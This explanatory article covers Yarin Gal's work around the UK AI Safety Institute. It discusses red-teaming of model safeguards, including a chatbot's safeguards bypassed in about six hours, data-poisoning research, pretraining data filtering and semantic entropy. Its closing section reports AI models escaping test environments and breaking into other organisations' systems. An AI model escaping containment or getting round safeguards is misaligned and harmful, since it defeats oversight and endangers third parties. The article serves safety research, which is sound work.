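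Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways to govern technology, joined the Taskforce on secondment to design tests of AI's effects on society. This answers the charge that the Taskforce ignored present harms, but it doesn't settle whether the government had its priorities right. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) later judged the UK's efforts as a whole favourably, calling the country a global leader in coordinating AI safety. They wrote the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose researchers are more likely than trade unionists to value that kind of leadership.

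Tarassenko was responding to the Prime Minister, and the conference concerned national policy, so neither was criticising Gal.

The further worry that the Taskforce relied too much on one school of thought has some basis. Its chair had signed the extinction statement, as had Bengio and Paul Christiano from its advisory board, and the organisation that published the statement was one of the Taskforce's partners. But the board also included national security officials and a practising family doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard. Another partner, the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, assigned its Taskforce work to Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in checking safety-critical software. Gal himself is a poor example of the supposed bias, since before 2023 he had written about safety mainly in areas like medical scans and self-driving cars.

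## What Gal has said and worked on since the appointment

Measuring a model's uncertainty doesn't prevent harm caused by correct answers. If a chatbot would give the same correct help with a biological weapon every time, a rule that sends uncertain answers to a human would let it through. An uncertainty measure could even help the person asking by showing which answers to trust. Preventing this kind of harm requires safeguards such as training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or removing dangerous material from its training data. Gal has worked on both uncertainty and misuse since 2023.

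### The Safeguards team

According to his University of Oxford page, Gal founded the Safeguards team at the Taskforce, which would mean between September and November 2023. He may have founded it later, since the page does not list his directorship at AISI separately. The team's lead, Xander Davies, is Gal's doctoral student at Oxford, according to *UKAISI Red-Team* from MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers.

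In *Safeguards in 2025+*, a February 2025 talk, Davies (2025) defined safeguards as the technical controls that model providers use to reduce risk, in his case mainly the risk of misuse. He said the team had spent much of its time in 2024 testing how hard it was to get harmful information out of models, and that attacking was much easier than defending. He expected both attacks and defences to improve in 2025 and named two main goals. One was to make closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, harder to misuse. The other was to protect ordinary users whose AI agents encounter hostile material from third parties.

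Davies argued that closed models are worth prioritising even if criminals can download a capable open one, because limiting misuse of closed models helps keep defenders ahead and gives society time to prepare. That argument is strongest while the best open models are well behind the best closed ones. He also wanted to make open models harder to misuse, but thought this would be much more difficult.

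By 2026 this work belonged to AISI's Red Team, which Davies leads. According to AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice, one part of the Red Team tests safeguards against misuse and shares its findings with governments and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Two other parts look for models that act against their developers' intentions and test the measures meant to contain them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The testers are specialists, so most criminals would probably need longer, but the result suggests that the safeguards on a leading model still did more to delay misuse than to prevent it.

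AISI also looks for help outside government. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that AISI had recently invited researchers to collaborate on safeguards, evaluation methods and safety cases (structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable). According to AISI's *Academic Engagement*, projects usually last four to six months and AISI shares the results publicly. Early examples included a project at Carnegie Mellon University on unlearning, or removing knowledge from a trained model, and a survey of unlearning with Oxford. Both sources are AISI's own accounts, and neither mentions Gal.

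Gal and 13 co-authors released *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark that measures whether AI agents, which can use tools such as web search, will carry out harmful tasks. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of malicious training documents needed to corrupt a model hardly changes with the model's size. Davies helped lead the study, which called for more research on defences.

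### Testing for malicious use

Gal's fullest public account of his thinking since the appointment is *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, an essay he posted on his Oxford page on 11 March 2024. He wrote that he had spent the past six months helping the Taskforce's evaluation teams define their research questions and refine their tests. He added that the essay was not about AISI.

It starts with an example from his earlier field, a competition Gal helped run in 2019 and 2020 in which programs marked brain tumours on MRI scans and flagged the places where they were uncertain. The organisers found it difficult to write a measure of safety. If it penalised only false alarms, for instance, a program could get a perfect score by never reporting a tumour. Even after several rounds of repairs, some entrants inflated their scores by exploiting a numerical flaw in one of the calculations. Gal compared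 this to Volkswagen's cars, which polluted less in the laboratory than on the road, and his first principle was to assume that somebody wants to beat the test.

Malicious use makes testing harder, because the user can try any number of instructions and keep whichever does the most harm. In symbols, let r(a) be the share of test questions that a system answers unsafely after instruction a. The true risk is the largest value of r(a) over every possible instruction. A tester can try only a limited set A, and

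max r(a) over A ≤ max r(a) over all instructions

So the measured risk is a lower bound. In Gal's toy example, a cooking assistant gives an unsafe answer to one of two questions, for a score of 0.5. A more determined user then raises the score to 1. More testing can raise the bound but can't show that a model is safe.

An estimate can also be too high. Suppose a tester tries 100 equally weak instructions, each producing unsafe answers 10 percent of the time, and asks 20 questions with each. There is about a 99 percent probability that, by chance alone, at least one instruction will produce unsafe answers to 25 percent or more of its questions. If the tester reports only the worst result, the system will look much more dangerous than it is under any of these instructions. The standard remedy in machine learning is to pick the worst instruction on one set of questions and report its score on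 another. Gal also wanted different people to design the measure and attack the system, because one person doing both might not attack hard enough or might let a flaw in the measure exaggerate the risk.

He described this second kind of correction as putting an upper bound on the risk for a fixed adversarial setting. Because the setting is fixed, the bound does not cover what a more skilful attacker could do.

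A tester's doubt about a system somewhat resembles epistemic uncertainty, since more testing can reduce it. But a tester can be uncertain about a model whose own outputs show no uncertainty. The statistics also differ, because an average over typical inputs gives little protection against an opponent looking for the worst one.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Open-weight models are especially hard to safeguard because their developers can't monitor how people use them or recall the copies. Researchers had also repeatedly found that extra training could undo existing protections within a few hundred steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

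Gal was one of three senior advisers on the study, with Geoffrey Irving and Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI. Biderman had the original idea, and Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper led the experiments.

The filter had two stages. The first searched each training document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats. About 92 percent of documents passed this search. A small classifier then sorted the rest into worrying documents and ordinary biology, using less than 1 percent as much computation as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word search had flagged.

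O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one of the models on the unfiltered data for comparison.

To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Someone who always chose the longest of the four options would score 46 percent, against 25 percent for guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on that version.

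The main result is that the filtered models substantially resisted later training on the kind of text that the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues continued this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and found more than ten times as much resistance as the best existing methods had given. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful topics. It quickly stopped working even when the extra training used ordinary Wikipedia text, though training on that text had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

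Filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities in tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. But the filter also removed a good deal of harmless text, and O'Brien and colleagues warned that this could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

The filtered models' main weakness is that they can use the missing information if a user supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool might therefore find what its training had left out. The harm may be limited, since a person could run the same search without the model. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using supplied text, so the two methods complement each other. But no defence in the study withstood both further training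 and supplied information.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic language found that this sometimes made their models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be rude or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts. If they are right, filtering can keep a model from learning about a subject but can't make it behave well.

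It is unclear how much protection 10,000 steps would give in practice. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, and thought that good training data might be harder to obtain. Their models were also weaker than other open models of the same size, and a multiple-choice test is very different from laboratory work. They also cited Gal's essay in noting that their own attempts to break the safeguards could give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker might achieve.

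### Semantic entropy

Gal continued his research on uncertainty at Oxford. In 2023, before the appointment, he, Lorenz Kuhn and Sebastian Farquhar had presented a method for estimating uncertainty in language models at a conference. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* in June 2024, extends that method.

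The method is meant to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily when someone asks the same question again. For example, when asked which protein a certain cancer drug targets, a language model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a different one. Counting how often the wording differs is not enough, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy deals with this in three steps. The software asks the model the same question several times. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. Finally, it computes the entropy over the groups:

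SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c. In the simplest version, this is the share of the answers in that group.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers when someone asks for the capital of Australia. Seven mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If every wording counted as a different answer, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30. If all ten answers meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero, but the entropy over wordings would still be 2.30.

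Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions, taking ten answers to each question. They scored each method by the probability that it would give a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. A classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687, and did worse on questions unlike those it was trained on.

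They also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-documented people and checked 150 claims from them. Semantic entropy again did better overall than asking the model. Elsewhere, it made some mistakes, such as treating "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers about when a television service started.

The method's biggest limit is that it misses errors a model makes consistently. If the model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it ten times, the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this and said such errors need separate treatment.

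MC dropout changes the network on every run, whereas semantic entropy leaves the weights alone and varies only the random choice of words. It therefore doesn't directly measure disagreement between different settings of the weights, which is how a Bayesian identifies epistemic uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues did not try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that the method captures only aleatoric uncertainty, and gives the example of two questions, one on a subject the model saw often in training and one on a subject it hardly saw. If all five answers to each question agree, both questions get a score of zero. This is a fair objection to relying on agreement, but models often give inconsistent answers when they lack information, which is probably why the method worked as well as it did.

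Other researchers have since measured how much the consistent errors matter. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, while methods that read the model's internal activity scored between 0.77 and 0.92. The test was harder on semantic entropy than the original experiments were, because it used five answers per question instead of ten and a setting that makes answers less varied. Still, a low score is expected on questions chosen to catch confident mistakes.

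One possible addition is to check the probabilities of the words a model produces. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that this could in principle catch a consistent error, if the model gave its own words a low probability. The check may not work for small models. In one example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model with half a billion weights gave a wrong answer with no measurable uncertainty about its words, but five repeated answers fell into four groups, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. This is a little puzzling, because a word with a probability close to 1 should rarely change between attempts, but the two measurements may have used different settings.

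Small samples can also miss some of a model's answers. An answer that a model gives 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of not appearing in ten attempts. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the simplest version of semantic entropy gives values that are too low. The paper's version corrects for the meanings that a small sample misses, and it detected wrong answers at least as well as many leading methods.

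These results matter for medicine, where Gal had long wanted models to warn their users. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a possible safety gate because it needs no retraining and works with different models. A hospital could use it to send inconsistent answers to a doctor for review. The hospital would still need another check for outdated or mistaken advice that the model gives consistently.

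### Public statements on risk

Gal does not seem to have said publicly how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is. On 12 August 2025, he called open-weight models a "massive challenge" and said that researchers had made great progress with safeguards, according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025). He asked how to build "models that we can distribute to all without raising risks of misuse", and did not suggest that developers should stop releasing open-weight models.

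In October 2026 Gal signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* as an Oxford professor. Its 420 signatories included Yoshua Bengio. Several organisations had disclosed that their AI models had escaped from poorly secured test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems. The signatories predict that such incidents will continue without immediate changes, and that future ones will do far more damage to critical infrastructure.

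The signatories asked organisations that develop, deploy or test models with hacking abilities to contain those models much more securely, at first by disconnecting them from the internet. They also proposed an international body to set standards for alignment and containment. Organisations would have to report containment failures to it, and the reports would eventually become public.

The letter is about models that take harmful actions themselves, whereas Gal's 2024 essay and 2025 statement discussed people who misuse models. It gives misaligned goals as one possible cause, but acknowledges that the incidents can be seen as lapses in ordinary computer security. Gal's signature shows that he supported better containment and more alignment research, but not how much of the danger he attributes to the models' goals.
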